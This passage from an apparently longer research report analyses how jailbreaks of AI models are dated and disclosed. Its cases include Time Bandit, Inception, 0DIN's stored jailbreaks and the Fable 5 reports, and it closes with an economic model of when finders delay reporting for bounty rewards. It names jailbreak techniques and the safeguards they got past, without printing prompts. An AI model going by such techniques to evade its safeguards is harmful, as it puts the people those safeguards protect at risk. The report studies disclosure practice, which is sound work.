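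An outside analyst can't correct for this, because 0DIN's public report pages have no field for when it contacted the vendor. CERT/CC does publish that date. It notified OpenAI of a ChatGPT jailbreak on December 16, 2024 and made the flaw public 45 days later, on January 30, 2025 (Cullen, 2025). The notification date is much closer to N than any date on 0DIN's pages, though it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI read the message that day.

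### No date of first success

0DIN doesn't appear to ask finders when they first got a jailbreak to work. Its *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* lists what a submission should contain: a title, a summary, the affected models, the type of safeguard that failed, the prompts and responses, the interface used, and any supporting screenshots or recordings. The list doesn't include the date of first success. A finder might mention that date in the summary, and a screenshot might show a date, but the screenshot could equally come from a later run made for the report.

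Figueroa wrote that the portal's submission system minimizes the time between the discovery of a flaw and its evaluation. Without the date of discovery, 0DIN can't confirm this from its own timeline. It can measure the time from submission to decision, but a finder may have had the jailbreak for an hour or half a year before submitting it.

If 0DIN did ask for the date, it could define success more precisely than most programs. Its standard tests score how much prohibited content a model has produced, and the guide sets pass marks of 70% or 80%. The choice of pass mark matters, because in the seven-model report that AVID copied, all seven models are listed as affected but only four reached 70%. Eddings (2026) announced in *0DIN Expands* that a jailbreak must also work in at least two of the tested categories. A jailbreak that worked in one category in March and in a second in May would not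 meet this rule until May.

0DIN's public report pages don't give the missing date either. Each page has a "Disclosed On" date and a "Published On" date. For *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Plagiarism Detection" Tactic*, these are July 3, 2025 and August 13, 2026, 406 days apart. For another report (0DIN, 2025), they are March 13 and August 1, 2025, 141 days apart. The publication date is clear enough, but neither page defines "Disclosed".

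It could be the day the finder disclosed the jailbreak to 0DIN, which would make it R, or the day 0DIN disclosed the jailbreak to the vendor, which would make it close to N. It could also be the day 0DIN released the report to customers of its threat feed, a subscription service that provides information about jailbreaks and other flaws. That is unlikely for the two reports above, because Product Hunt's *0DIN.ai Threat Intel* (2025) puts the feed's launch on July 15, 2025, later than both, though some customers may have had access before then. An analyst would still have to choose between R and N, and the difference between them is what the analyst would want to measure.

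The threat feed's documentation doesn't make clear which event the dates record. 0DIN's *Overview Tab* defines "Disclosed on" only as the disclosure date. The catalog described in 0DIN's *Reports* has a single date column, "Release", for the day 0DIN disclosed or published each report. If some rows use the date of disclosure and others the date of publication, their dates could differ by more than a year for reasons unrelated to the jailbreaks. Researchers may occasionally give the date of discovery in the feed's longer accounts of their methods and observations.

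Since May 2026, 0DIN has also released its public reports as a weekly dataset. According to *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026), the dataset's contents include the type of flaw, the model, the researcher and a summary, but no discovery date. Each weekly release has a timestamp, so an analyst can compare successive releases to find the week in which a report first appeared. This is a useful check on the publication date but does not help with F.

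Copies of 0DIN reports elsewhere can have misleading dates. AVID's copy of the report on seven models has a "Date Reported" of February 19, 2026, and so does its copy of a different 0DIN report credited to someone else. AVID probably imported the reports together and recorded the import date, although two researchers could have reported on the same day. An analyst who used that date as R could place the report much too late and overestimate the reporting delay.

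### Stored jailbreaks and new Claude models

0DIN keeps the jailbreaks it has collected and tries them on new models. On June 16, 2026, Hall reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks had worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and suspended access on June 12. Hall wrote that the 11 jailbreaks worked within hours of the release and that 0DIN had to stop testing when access ended. He therefore called 11 a minimum and expected the number to rise once access resumed.

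The results show that a platform can have a technique on record before the model it works on is released. 0DIN had all 11 jailbreaks in its catalog before anyone outside Anthropic and its invited testers could use Fable 5. The program began in June 2024, so some could have been there for up to two years, but Hall gave no dates for individual jailbreaks.

Bounty records normally can't date a jailbreak's first use, U, but U can be dated for these 11. Nobody could have used them against the public version of Fable 5 before its release on June 9, and 0DIN's own tests, which count as use, succeeded within hours of the release. U is therefore June 9, or June 10 at the latest. The end of the lag can't be dated, because Hall didn't say whether or when 0DIN had told Anthropic about the jailbreaks.

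Anthropic may well have known about these techniques already. 0DIN could have notified it of them when researchers first reported them against older models, and Anthropic's testers could have tried them on Fable 5 before the launch. 0DIN's subscriber catalog also includes reports from outside sources, so some of the 11 may already have been public. If Anthropic knew before June 9 that a technique worked on the new model, there was no period of unnoticed use.

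The counts also contain no evidence of misuse. Hall reported that the jailbreaks worked when 0DIN tried them, which shows that a malicious user could have used them, not that one did. The counts are also consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. 0DIN's standard tests include the reproduction of copyrighted text as well as dangerous substances, and a technique can pass some of them without being universal.

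Hall presented the fall from 130 to 91 to 11 as a sign that Anthropic's models were becoming harder to jailbreak. That is plausible, but the three numbers aren't fully comparable. He didn't give the size of the catalog at each test, so success rates can't be calculated. If the catalog had grown between tests, the counts would understate the improvement. The Fable 5 test was interrupted, and a longer one might have found more than 11, which would make the improvement smaller. Hall also didn't report how many times 0DIN tried each jailbreak, so the counts may leave out some that work only occasionally.

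It would also help to know how many of the 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 were among the 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, since some may be newer techniques that 0DIN added in the meantime. With results for each jailbreak, an analyst could follow a technique from its first report through successive models and see when it stopped working. A later test of Fable 5 would also need a separate entry, because Anthropic added a classifier before the model returned in July.

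0DIN has a commercial interest in these results. It uses its researchers' reports to build security products, and it shows the prompts and responses in its threat feed only to paying customers. Hall's post advertises 0DIN's scanner, a tool that tests AI systems against known attacks, and argues that companies should test their models systematically. He also gave Anthropic credit for the lower counts, so the post isn't simply an attempt to make the models look weak. But 0DIN chose the tests, ran them and published the totals, and outsiders can't repeat the work with public information. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 reports and counts another 796 as hidden.

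The subscription feed gives developers another way to learn of a jailbreak. 0DIN promises customers access to reports hundreds of days before publication. A developer could read about a flaw in its own model there if it subscribes, or hear about it from a subscriber. N could then fall before the developer answers 0DIN's message. The date would be in the developer's records or 0DIN's access logs, not in the timeline of the original report.

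## Cases in which the delay before reporting can be dated

Bounty records rarely give the date of a finder's first success (F), so analysts have to get it elsewhere. Some finders have given the date to journalists or in papers, and a model's release date is the earliest possible F for any jailbreak of the public version. Excluding contests, at least eight public cases from 2024 to 2026 have both this kind of evidence and a date when someone reported or published the jailbreak. Only one of the eight, a ChatGPT jailbreak called Time Bandit, has both the finder's own date for F and a record of when a coordinator notified the developer.

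The dates needed to measure this delay are also scarce in ordinary software security. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) collected public records on 3,756 software flaws with evidence of exploitation and found no dated report to the vendor for any of them. The records include 362 "discovery" dates, but these are the days a software distributor (Red Hat in all but one case) learned of the flaw.

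### Time Bandit

David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, discovered the Time Bandit jailbreak in November 2024 while studying how ChatGPT's GPT-4o model makes decisions. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) gives December 16, 2024 as the date OpenAI was notified and January 30, 2025 as the publication date. The recorded notice therefore came 16 to 45 days after the discovery, depending on the day in November when Kuszmar first succeeded.

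The November date comes from one interview, which Kuszmar gave to the news site BleepingComputer. Heise's *ChatGPT* and SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* both take the date from BleepingComputer's article, which Digitpatrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics* reprints. Kuszmar said he noticed odd behavior in the model and then probed further, so the day he noticed it may be earlier than the day he had a working jailbreak.

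Kuszmar spent much of the interval trying to report the jailbreak. According to Heise, he contacted OpenAI shortly after the discovery but was only referred to Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting flaws. He considered the material too sensitive to file with a third party. He then tried the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other government bodies, but none helped. In December BleepingComputer tried to contact OpenAI for him and received no response, so it referred him to CERT/CC, which reached the company.

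The referral to CERT/CC came after BleepingComputer's attempt in December, so the date CERT/CC received the report, R, must fall between December 1 and December 16. CERT/CC then notified OpenAI within 15 days.

To separate withholding from failed contact, let C be the date on which the finder first tries to tell the developer. The reporting delay then has two parts:

R − F = (C − F) + (R − C)

C − F is the time before the finder contacted the developer, and R − C is the time it then took to find someone who would accept the report. If Heise's account is right, C − F was short for Time Bandit and R − C made up most of the delay. Kuszmar added to R − C by choosing not to report through Bugcrowd, where the report would have been timestamped weeks earlier. But it might not have gone any further, because OpenAI's bounty, which opened in 2023, excluded jailbreaks.

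The true date of developer notice, N, could also be earlier than December 16, because someone at OpenAI may have read Kuszmar's first message or BleepingComputer's. If Kuszmar's message described the jailbreak, OpenAI could have known about it within days of the discovery, even though nobody there acted on it.

Time Bandit still worked after OpenAI learned of it. In CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT removed the offending prompt and then answered it anyway, although CERT/CC described the flaw as mitigated in its note. BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak still worked around the day of publication, 61 to 90 days after Kuszmar's first success. The discovery lag therefore covers only part of the time during which people could use the jailbreak.

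### Inception

Kuszmar reported a second jailbreak, called Inception, which worked on eight AI services. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers both Inception and a jailbreak found by Jacob Liddle. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on March 6, 2025. It notified Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published the note on April 25. The first five companies therefore had 50 days' notice before publication, Meta had 38 and X had 17.

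Using March 6 as N for every company would make X's discovery lag 33 days too short. CERT/CC's note doesn't explain the later dates, and it gives no date for Microsoft, although it lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services. It also gives each company only one notification date for both jailbreaks. If Liddle's report arrived after March 6, the developers would have learned of his jailbreak later than the note suggests.

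Neither finder's F is public, but Kuszmar must have succeeded against at least one service by March 6, and CERT/CC reports that nearly identical wording worked on all of them. If Inception already worked on X's chatbot Grok by that date, at least 33 days passed before X received notice. On the same assumption, the minimum for Meta is 12 days. The finder wasn't responsible for this delay, having already reported the jailbreak to the coordinator.

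DeepSeek's is the only dated reply in the note. The company responded on March 27, three weeks after CERT/CC's message, so it had read the report by then. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. For each of the other six companies, the note lists a notification date but no statement, although according to the note various vendors had provided statements and changed their services.

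### The Fable 5 reports

The limits on F are much tighter for Claude Fable 5, because the public had access to it for only three days before Anthropic suspended it. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the night of June 11 to share its researchers' report. Amazon therefore had a working technique against the public version for at most about two days before it told the government.

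Anthropic knew by Friday, June 12, but accounts differ on the hour. An administration official told Axios that officials had talked to the company for hours early that day, trying to get it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. On any of these accounts, N − F is at most three days.

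The discovery lag was also at most three days. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days, so its logs should have covered the entire period, and it could have searched them for uses of the technique before Amazon's. Anthropic has not published such a search.

Amazon's researchers may have developed the technique earlier. Neither Anthropic nor Axios specifies whether Amazon was among the private organizations that tested Fable's safeguards before release. If it was, the researchers could have had the technique for more than three days, though the model was not yet public during the additional time.

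Anthropic and 0DIN disagree about which jailbreak led to the suspension. Anthropic later wrote that the export controls came after the government discovered the Amazon report. CyberScoop also named the report as the cause, and Axios' sources described Amazon's calls to officials. Hall, writing for 0DIN on June 16, instead named a jailbreak that the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published a few days before the suspension.

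There is stronger evidence that Amazon's report, rather than Pliny's post, prompted officials to act. Anthropic had been working with the government and Amazon on the case for about two weeks when it gave its account, while Hall offered no evidence that officials acted because of Pliny's post. Public attention to the post could still have added to their concern. Hall's account is more useful as evidence that someone published a claimed jailbreak within three days of release, and 0DIN's eleven stored jailbreaks worked within hours. Pliny's post gives a publication date, P, but no report date.

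Anthropic disputed how serious the Amazon finding was. It said the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws that less capable models could also find. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic reported that every model it tested could do this, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic classed the technique as a minor jailbreak because it gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution.

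Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reported a stronger objection from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and says she was the only outside expert to read the report. She maintained that no jailbreak had occurred. Her view has some weight because she read the evidence, but she got the report from Anthropic. Administration officials considered the finding a national security threat, and a source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed it as isolated.

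The technique probably counts as a jailbreak under the definition used for bounty records, since Anthropic described it as getting the model to do something the safeguards were set to block. Its low severity doesn't change the dates. But an analyst who counts only serious jailbreaks would exclude the case and lose one of the few with a firm upper limit on the discovery lag.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic also mentioned other potential jailbreaks that people had disclosed to it, and described them as harmless or minor. Any that worked on the public version must also have reached Anthropic within three days of first success. Anthropic did not give their number or dates.

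### Other limits from release dates

Release dates can also limit F for entries in 0DIN's catalog. One jailbreak (0DIN, 2026) has a "Disclosed On" date of December 18, 2025 and a publication date of July 20, 2026. Its page lists 21 affected models, including GPT-5 mini. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* dates GPT-5's release to August 7, 2025. The jailbreak can't have worked on the public version of GPT-5 mini before that day, so at most 133 days passed between its first success on that model and the "Disclosed On" date.

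That limit doesn't apply to the other 20 models. The finder may have used the same technique on the older GPT-4o long before August. It also isn't clear whether the finder or 0DIN's staff first tried the technique on GPT-5 mini.

A second page from 0DIN (2026) lists a jailbreak as "Disclosed" on February 23, 2026 and published three days later. The same interval was 214 days for the GPT-5 mini entry. Because the interval varies this much, a publication date can't replace a missing report date.

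*Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026), a self-published record, gives a shorter upper limit on the delay but is a weaker source. Its author claims to have reported a way of getting prohibited content from several Claude models and then waited 94 days without a fix. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, 58 days into the wait, so the wait began on February 17. The author reported the problem again three days after the release, so the delay for Opus 4.7 was at most three days. The date when the problem was first found is unknown.

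Nobody appears to have verified this record independently. Its title refers to non-response, though it includes two responses from Anthropic. The author also notes that Anthropic never restricted the reporting account, but that doesn't show that its monitoring missed the activity.

### Dates in researchers' papers

Researchers who publish jailbreaks often describe how they told the developers, but most of these accounts begin with the report. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its authors contacted OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on January 21, 2026. The paper appeared in June, while disclosure was still in progress. It provides a usable report date (R) for all four companies but does not give the date the jailbreak was found (F).

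*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) contains a more detailed timeline for a related kind of attack, which removes a model's safeguards through additional training rather than through prompts. The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on January 17, 2025, filed a formal security report on January 23 and received a bounty on February 21. The bounty platform's record would presumably begin on January 23, six days after OpenAI first heard of the problem. The researchers wrote that they contacted OpenAI soon after the discovery, but didn't date the discovery.

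*Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) gives an approximate date for the discovery but none for the report to the companies. The researchers found in late October or early November 2024 that their technique worked on most of the language models they tried. They then gathered evidence and "promptly" told the companies. The paper came out in January 2025, so if "late October" means October 21 at the earliest, the reporting delay was less than 15 weeks. It was probably much shorter, because the researchers wanted to give the companies time for repairs before publication.

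The researchers had first tried the idea in May 2023 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, without success. Counting from that attempt would add about 17 months to the delay, although they had no working jailbreak during that time. They support the 2023 date with a link to the original ChatGPT conversation, whose creation date readers can check. Other finders could use their chat histories in the same way as evidence of F.

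Some papers have no report date because the researchers saw no need to report. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were not reported to the companies, on the grounds that the methods were already widely known. The companies may still not have known that these methods worked on the versions tested.

Other testers, like the finders in Anthropic's bounty, report how long they worked but give no date. For example, Digital Today reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in about six hours of testing.

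### Failed contact as a cause of delay

Kuszmar's difficulty in finding someone to take his report was not unusual. The findings in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) were emailed to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20. The team received no meaningful feedback, so they wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses appeared in Anthropic's papers. On May 20 they also sent two reports to Google through Gemini's reporting feature and received no reply. They sent one to OpenAI through a web form the same day, and its support staff thanked them and passed the findings to the responsible teams.

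The researchers had a reportable finding by April 30 at the latest, at least 20 days before they wrote to OpenAI and Google. If the technique already worked on those companies' models in April, the researchers delayed reporting to both by at least 20 days. For Anthropic, the known delay came from failed contact. The researchers' record has an R in April but no evidence of N, because their email went unanswered and could have reached a person that day or never.

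*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a longer delay. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training program MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, where the company's bounty rules direct reports about model behavior. He had received only an automated reply when he and Gleave, who heads the testing organization FAR.AI, published their article on August 3, 2026, at least 276 days after the email.

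Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's built-in reporting options. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but can't explain the jailbreak method used to get it and receives no acknowledgment. Even if Google stores the time of each complaint, an analyst would have trouble telling a jailbreak report from an ordinary complaint. They have often had to approach people they know at the companies to get attention for a finding, which most independent researchers can't do.

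They suggest that fear of lawsuits could lead companies to leave reports unacknowledged, since a written record of a known danger might later help to prove negligence. But xAI may also have been silent because nobody was reading the inbox. In either case, the finder can show that the report was sent but can't prove that xAI received it.

OpenAI responded quickly to the security company Tenable in the same month that BleepingComputer got no answer. On December 10, 2024, Tenable (2025) emailed OpenAI to ask for a contact, received a reply and sent its full report. Tenable's finding was not a jailbreak, and the company was well known in the security industry. Either fact may explain the quick response, as may the email address Tenable used.

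### The dated cases compared

| Case | F | R | N | P | Source of dates | Resulting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Bandit | November 2024 | December 1–16, 2024 | December 16, 2024, as recorded | January 30, 2025 | F: the finder, in Digitpatrox; R: inferred from the same article; N and P: CERT/CC | N − F: 16 to 45 days |
| *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* | Late October or early November 2024 | Before publication | Unknown | January 2025 | The paper | R − F: less than 15 weeks |
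| Amazon's Fable 5 report | June 9, 2026 or later | June 11, to the government | June 12, 2026 at the latest | June 12, existence only | F: Anthropic's June 30 post; N and P: Anthropic's June 12 statement; R: Axios | N − F: at most 3 days |
| Pliny's Fable 5 jailbreak | June 9, 2026 or later | None known | Unknown | Before June 12, 2026 | F: Anthropic; P: Hall | P − F: at most 3 days |
| Second report on Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 or later | April 19, 2026 | Unknown | 2026 | *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, unverified | R − F: at most 3 days |
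| 0DIN entry, for GPT-5 mini | August 7, 2025 or later | December 18, 2025, if "Disclosed" means R | December 18, 2025, if it means N | July 20, 2026 | F: SC Media; the rest: 0DIN | "Disclosed" date − F: at most 133 days |
| Inception | March 6, 2025 or earlier | March 6, 2025 or earlier | March 6, March 18 or April 8, 2025 | April 25, 2025 | CERT/CC | N − F: at least 12 days for Meta and 33 for X, if it already worked there on March 6 |
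| *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* | April 2026 or earlier | April 2026 for Anthropic; May 20 for OpenAI and Google | Unknown | September 2026 | The paper | R − F: at least 20 days for OpenAI and Google, if it already worked there in April |

The delays in the last column are not comparable enough to average, because they end at different events and some are upper limits while others are lower limits. The three-day limits reflect how new the models were. Even a finder who is usually slow to report can't have held a jailbreak for more than three days if the model was released three days earlier. For a model that had been public for a year, the same method would give a limit of 365 days, even if the finder reported the jailbreak within an hour of finding it.

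### Why the published cases are not a random sample

Journalists are more likely to cover a finder whom a company ignored than one who got a reply the same afternoon. Suppose that 80 of 100 finders reach the developer in 2 days and the other 20 take 40 days. The average delay is 9.6 days. If the press covers one in 40 of the quick cases and one in four of the slow ones, it will report on two quick cases and five slow ones, with an average of about 29 days. The published average would be three times too high, although every article was accurate. (These numbers are invented.)

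Papers may overrepresent short delays. Researchers describe their disclosure partly to show that they behaved responsibly, so they have more reason to mention a prompt report than one they delayed for four months. Phrases such as "soon after" may be true, but a reader can't convert them into a number of days.

Many of the best-documented cases never become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological and chemical jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements, so successful participants usually can't describe their work publicly. The sample therefore contains few of the jailbreaks that developers paid for, although these are the ones most likely to have an exact F in the developer's logs. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is unpaid but doesn't require a confidentiality agreement, and finders may publish once they have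 agreed on the timing with the company. This channel could produce more dated cases, but only for cyber jailbreaks.

Every finder in the table also chose to tell somebody, so the sample leaves out people who use a jailbreak for fraud or sell it.

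## How rewards change when a finder reports

David Kuszmar's report on Time Bandit was late mainly because he couldn't find anyone to accept it. A finder whose jailbreak falls within a bounty's rules doesn't have that problem and could report it on the day it first works. Whether reporting that early earns the most depends on how the program pays.

### The payment rules

Since July 2026 OpenAI has offered $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, and it may pay smaller, unspecified amounts for partial results. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. 0DIN pays $500 to $15,000. Its *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $15,000 for extracting a model's inner workings. Under 0DIN's terms, a jailbreak rated high severity could earn up to $5,000.

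| Rule | Likely effect on the reporting delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first reporter gets the full reward | Shorter | A rival could report first |
| The flaw must be unpublished (0DIN) | Shorter | Anyone who posts it online ends the finder's claim |
| A universal jailbreak earns far more than a partial result | Longer | A finder with a partial result keeps working |
| More detailed answers earn more (Anthropic) | Longer | A finder keeps improving a jailbreak that already works |
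| The flaw must affect the latest models | Shorter before a model is replaced, longer if the finder saves the technique for the next one | Eligibility changes on the day of a release |
| Some topics earn nothing | Longer, or no report at all | The finder must extend the jailbreak to a paid topic or give up |

The pressure to report first varies between programs. In its April 2026 terms for GPT-5.5, OpenAI promised $25,000 to the first true universal jailbreak, so a finder could lose the reward to someone using a different technique. Anthropic pays for every new universal jailbreak, so a finder there loses out only if someone else reports the same technique first. OpenAI's July announcement omits the word "first", which may mean it now pays more than one finder.

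### When waiting pays

Suppose that a finder has a partial result and could either report it now or keep working towards a universal jailbreak. Reporting now pays p. Waiting pays B if she completes the jailbreak before a rival reports, and nothing if the rival is first. She completes it at an average rate of μ per day, rivals report at a rate of λ per day, and neither rate changes over time. Her chance of finishing first is μ/(μ + λ), so waiting is better when:

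Bμ/(μ + λ) > p

This example uses OpenAI's B of $50,000 and assumes that a partial result earns $5,000, that she needs 10 days on average to finish (μ = 1/10), and that a rival reports every 30 days on average (λ = 1/30). She has a 75% chance of finishing first, so waiting earns her $37,500 on average. The wait lasts until she finishes or a rival reports, which takes 1/(μ + λ) = 7.5 days on average. Reporting at once would pay better only if λ were more than nine times μ, with rivals reporting more often than about every 27 hours.

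Only the $50,000 is a real figure. Ten days is roughly how long a 30-hour search would take at three hours a day. Several finders in Anthropic's bounties reported working for about 30 hours, but those times cover the whole search, not just the last part.

The same rates give very different results for other rewards. The last column shows how much a day of the finder's time would have to be worth before waiting stopped being profitable.

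| Rewards | B | p | Value of waiting | Reporting at once is better if | Break-even cost of a day's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since July 2026 | $50,000 | $5,000 (assumed) | $37,500 | λ > 9μ | $4,333 |
| Anthropic | $35,000 | $10,000 (assumed) | $26,250 | λ > 2.5μ | $2,167 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 contest, 2025 | $25,000 | $10,000 | $18,750 | λ > 1.5μ | $1,167 |
| 0DIN, top and bottom of its listed range | $1,000 | $500 | $750 | λ > μ | $33 |

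A finder reporting to 0DIN who values her time at more than $33 a day is better off reporting immediately, while almost any finder in OpenAI's program would keep working before reporting. The programs with the largest rewards therefore probably have the longest reporting delays, although those rewards also lead people to find jailbreaks that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

OpenAI published the contest's $10,000 award in advance, but a finder in the current program has to guess her payout, p. If she expects a small payout, she has even more reason to wait before reporting.

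The model also assumes that the finder knows she will eventually succeed. Suppose instead that she thinks there is only a 50% chance that her technique can become universal. Each day without success makes her less confident. If q is her current estimate of that chance, another day of work gives her a chance of about qμ of gaining an extra B − p, and a chance of about λ of losing p. She should stop when the two balance:

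q = λp / (μ(B − p))

With the same numbers, q is 1/27, or about 4%. Her confidence falls from 50% to that level after about 33 days without success, and she then reports the partial result. If the technique could never have become universal, there is about a two-thirds chance that a rival has reported by then. Partial reports may therefore have longer delays than universal ones, because some come from finders who spent weeks trying to get further.

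### If a partial report could be upgraded

So far, reporting a partial result has meant giving up the larger reward. Now suppose that a program pays p at once and the remaining B − p if the finder completes the jailbreak before a rival reports. Reporting immediately is then worth:

p + (B − p)μ/(μ + λ) = $5,000 + $45,000 × 0.75 = $38,750

This is $1,250 more than waiting pays. Under this rule, reporting at once is better whatever the rates are, because the finder keeps p even if a rival wins.

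But a report also allows the developer to fix the weakness before she finishes. If a fix takes 10 days on average and would stop her work, her chance of completing the jailbreak first falls from 75% to 43%. Reporting at once is then worth only about $24,300, so waiting is again the better choice. With these inputs, the average fix would have to take more than 195 days for immediate reporting to be the better choice. A promise to upgrade the reward would therefore do little to encourage early reporting unless the finder could also continue on a test version without the fix.

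OpenAI's and Anthropic's public rules don't mention upgrades. Anthropic's requirement that a jailbreak be new might count against a finder whose earlier partial report revealed the technique. Anthropic's 2024 contest allowed a limited form of upgrade, though, by letting participants resubmit once.

### Raises and new models

Finders may also wait for the reward to go up. Anthropic has more than doubled its top reward since 2024, and OpenAI doubled its own in July 2026. If rivals report the same jailbreak once every 30 days on average, a finder who knows that the reward will double can expect to earn more by waiting if the raise is less than 21 days away (30 × ln 2).

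OpenAI's raise also covered GPT-5.5 for the last 18 days that the model was in scope. Someone who had withheld a GPT-5.5 jailbreak since June could have claimed $50,000 instead of $25,000. The announcement offered no extra money to anyone who had already reported one.

OpenAI used a better rule when it raised rewards in its separate bounty for software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the new rates also apply to reports still awaiting a reward, and OpenAI will pay the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. A finder who expects such terms loses nothing by reporting up to a month before a raise. Applying the same rule to jailbreak bounties would remove much of the reason to delay reporting.

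Some economists have proposed raising rewards on purpose. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes an auction suggested by Ozment in which the reward starts at R₀, rises by ε a day, and goes only to the first reporter. The increase is meant to compensate for flaws becoming harder to find. A finder who already has the flaw when the auction opens does best to report after 1/λ − R₀/ε days, where 1/λ is the average number of days before a rival reports it, or at once if the result is negative. If the reward starts at $10,000 and rises by $1,000 a day, and a rival takes 30 days on average, she does best to wait until day 20.

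The release of a new model can act as a deadline. OpenAI gave 18 days' notice before it dropped GPT-5.5 from its biology program. In the first example, the finder would still wait under such a deadline, since she can report the partial result on the last day. There is about a 9% chance that neither she nor a rival has succeeded by then. Partial reports should therefore cluster just before a change of scope, even if the discoveries were spread evenly over the preceding weeks.

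A finder could also save a technique for the next model, particularly if she expects a report now to help the developer protect that model. This is risky because the technique may not work on the next model. In Hall's tests of 0DIN's stored jailbreaks, 91 worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If the tests covered the same techniques, as few as 12% still worked on Fable 5, and the later reward might have to be more than eight times as large to justify waiting.

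Saving a technique this way makes the reporting delay look shorter than it was. Suppose someone finds a jailbreak in May, saves it, tries it on a new model the day the model is released in July, and reports it that evening. For the new model, the first success F and the report date R are hours apart. The record omits the two months when the jailbreak worked on the old model.

### What studies of software bounties found

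Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programs on HackerOne, using data up to February 2016. In most of the busiest programs, discoveries peaked within weeks of launch. Across all 35, the weekly number then fell roughly in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a program receives about 40% as many valid reports in week 10 as in week 1, and about 21% as many in week 50. But Twitter's program had an almost constant rate, and VKontakte's peaked months after it opened.

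Maillart and colleagues attribute most discoveries to the initial surge, but a program that followed their curve exactly for two years would receive only about a fifth of its reports in the first eight weeks. Programs where the surge does produce most discoveries must therefore receive many more early reports than the curve predicts.

A surge of reports soon after a program opens may come from finders who started work then and found the easiest flaws first, or from finders who already had flaws and were waiting for someone to pay for them. Reporting delays would be short in the first case and long in the second, but the peak would look the same, so it doesn't show how quickly finders reported. The data contain the dates of rewards, not of discoveries, and Maillart and colleagues explicitly leave human delays out of their model.

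The time needed to find a jailbreak could help separate the two groups. If someone reports a universal jailbreak on a program's first morning, and the model was already on sale, that person probably had it before the program opened. A report in the third week could be from either group.

Maillart and colleagues also found that hunters move to new programs. In their simplest regression, existing programs received about 1.2 fewer reports in a month for each new program that opened that month. Hunters had good reason to move, because their chance of finding another flaw in the same program fell faster than the rewards rose. If Anthropic received fewer jailbreak reports after OpenAI opened its standing program in July 2026, finders might have changed programs, perhaps leaving half-finished jailbreaks unreported.

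*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after Google raised its rewards in July 2024. The maximum for the most important systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while the lowest tier stayed the same. The paper compares 957 flaws, reported by 487 researchers between January 2023 and December 2024, with 367 flaws from two Google programs whose rewards had not changed.

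| Type of flaw | Reports per month before | Reports per month after | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% |

The increase was clearer for valuable reports than for reports overall. When rewards rose, the estimated jump for all flaws together was about 10 a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. For flaws in the most important systems, the estimated jump was 2.3 a month, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.028).

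That jump came quickly, given that these flaws can take months to find. Some researchers may already have found flaws, or had leads that had not seemed worth writing up for the old rewards. But Google had barely changed these rewards since 2013, so few people would have been holding back flaws in the hope of higher ones. Wang and colleagues think experienced researchers turned to more valuable targets, and that the increase also attracted a small group of very productive newcomers. They date each flaw by its report, so they can't measure how long anyone waited to report it.

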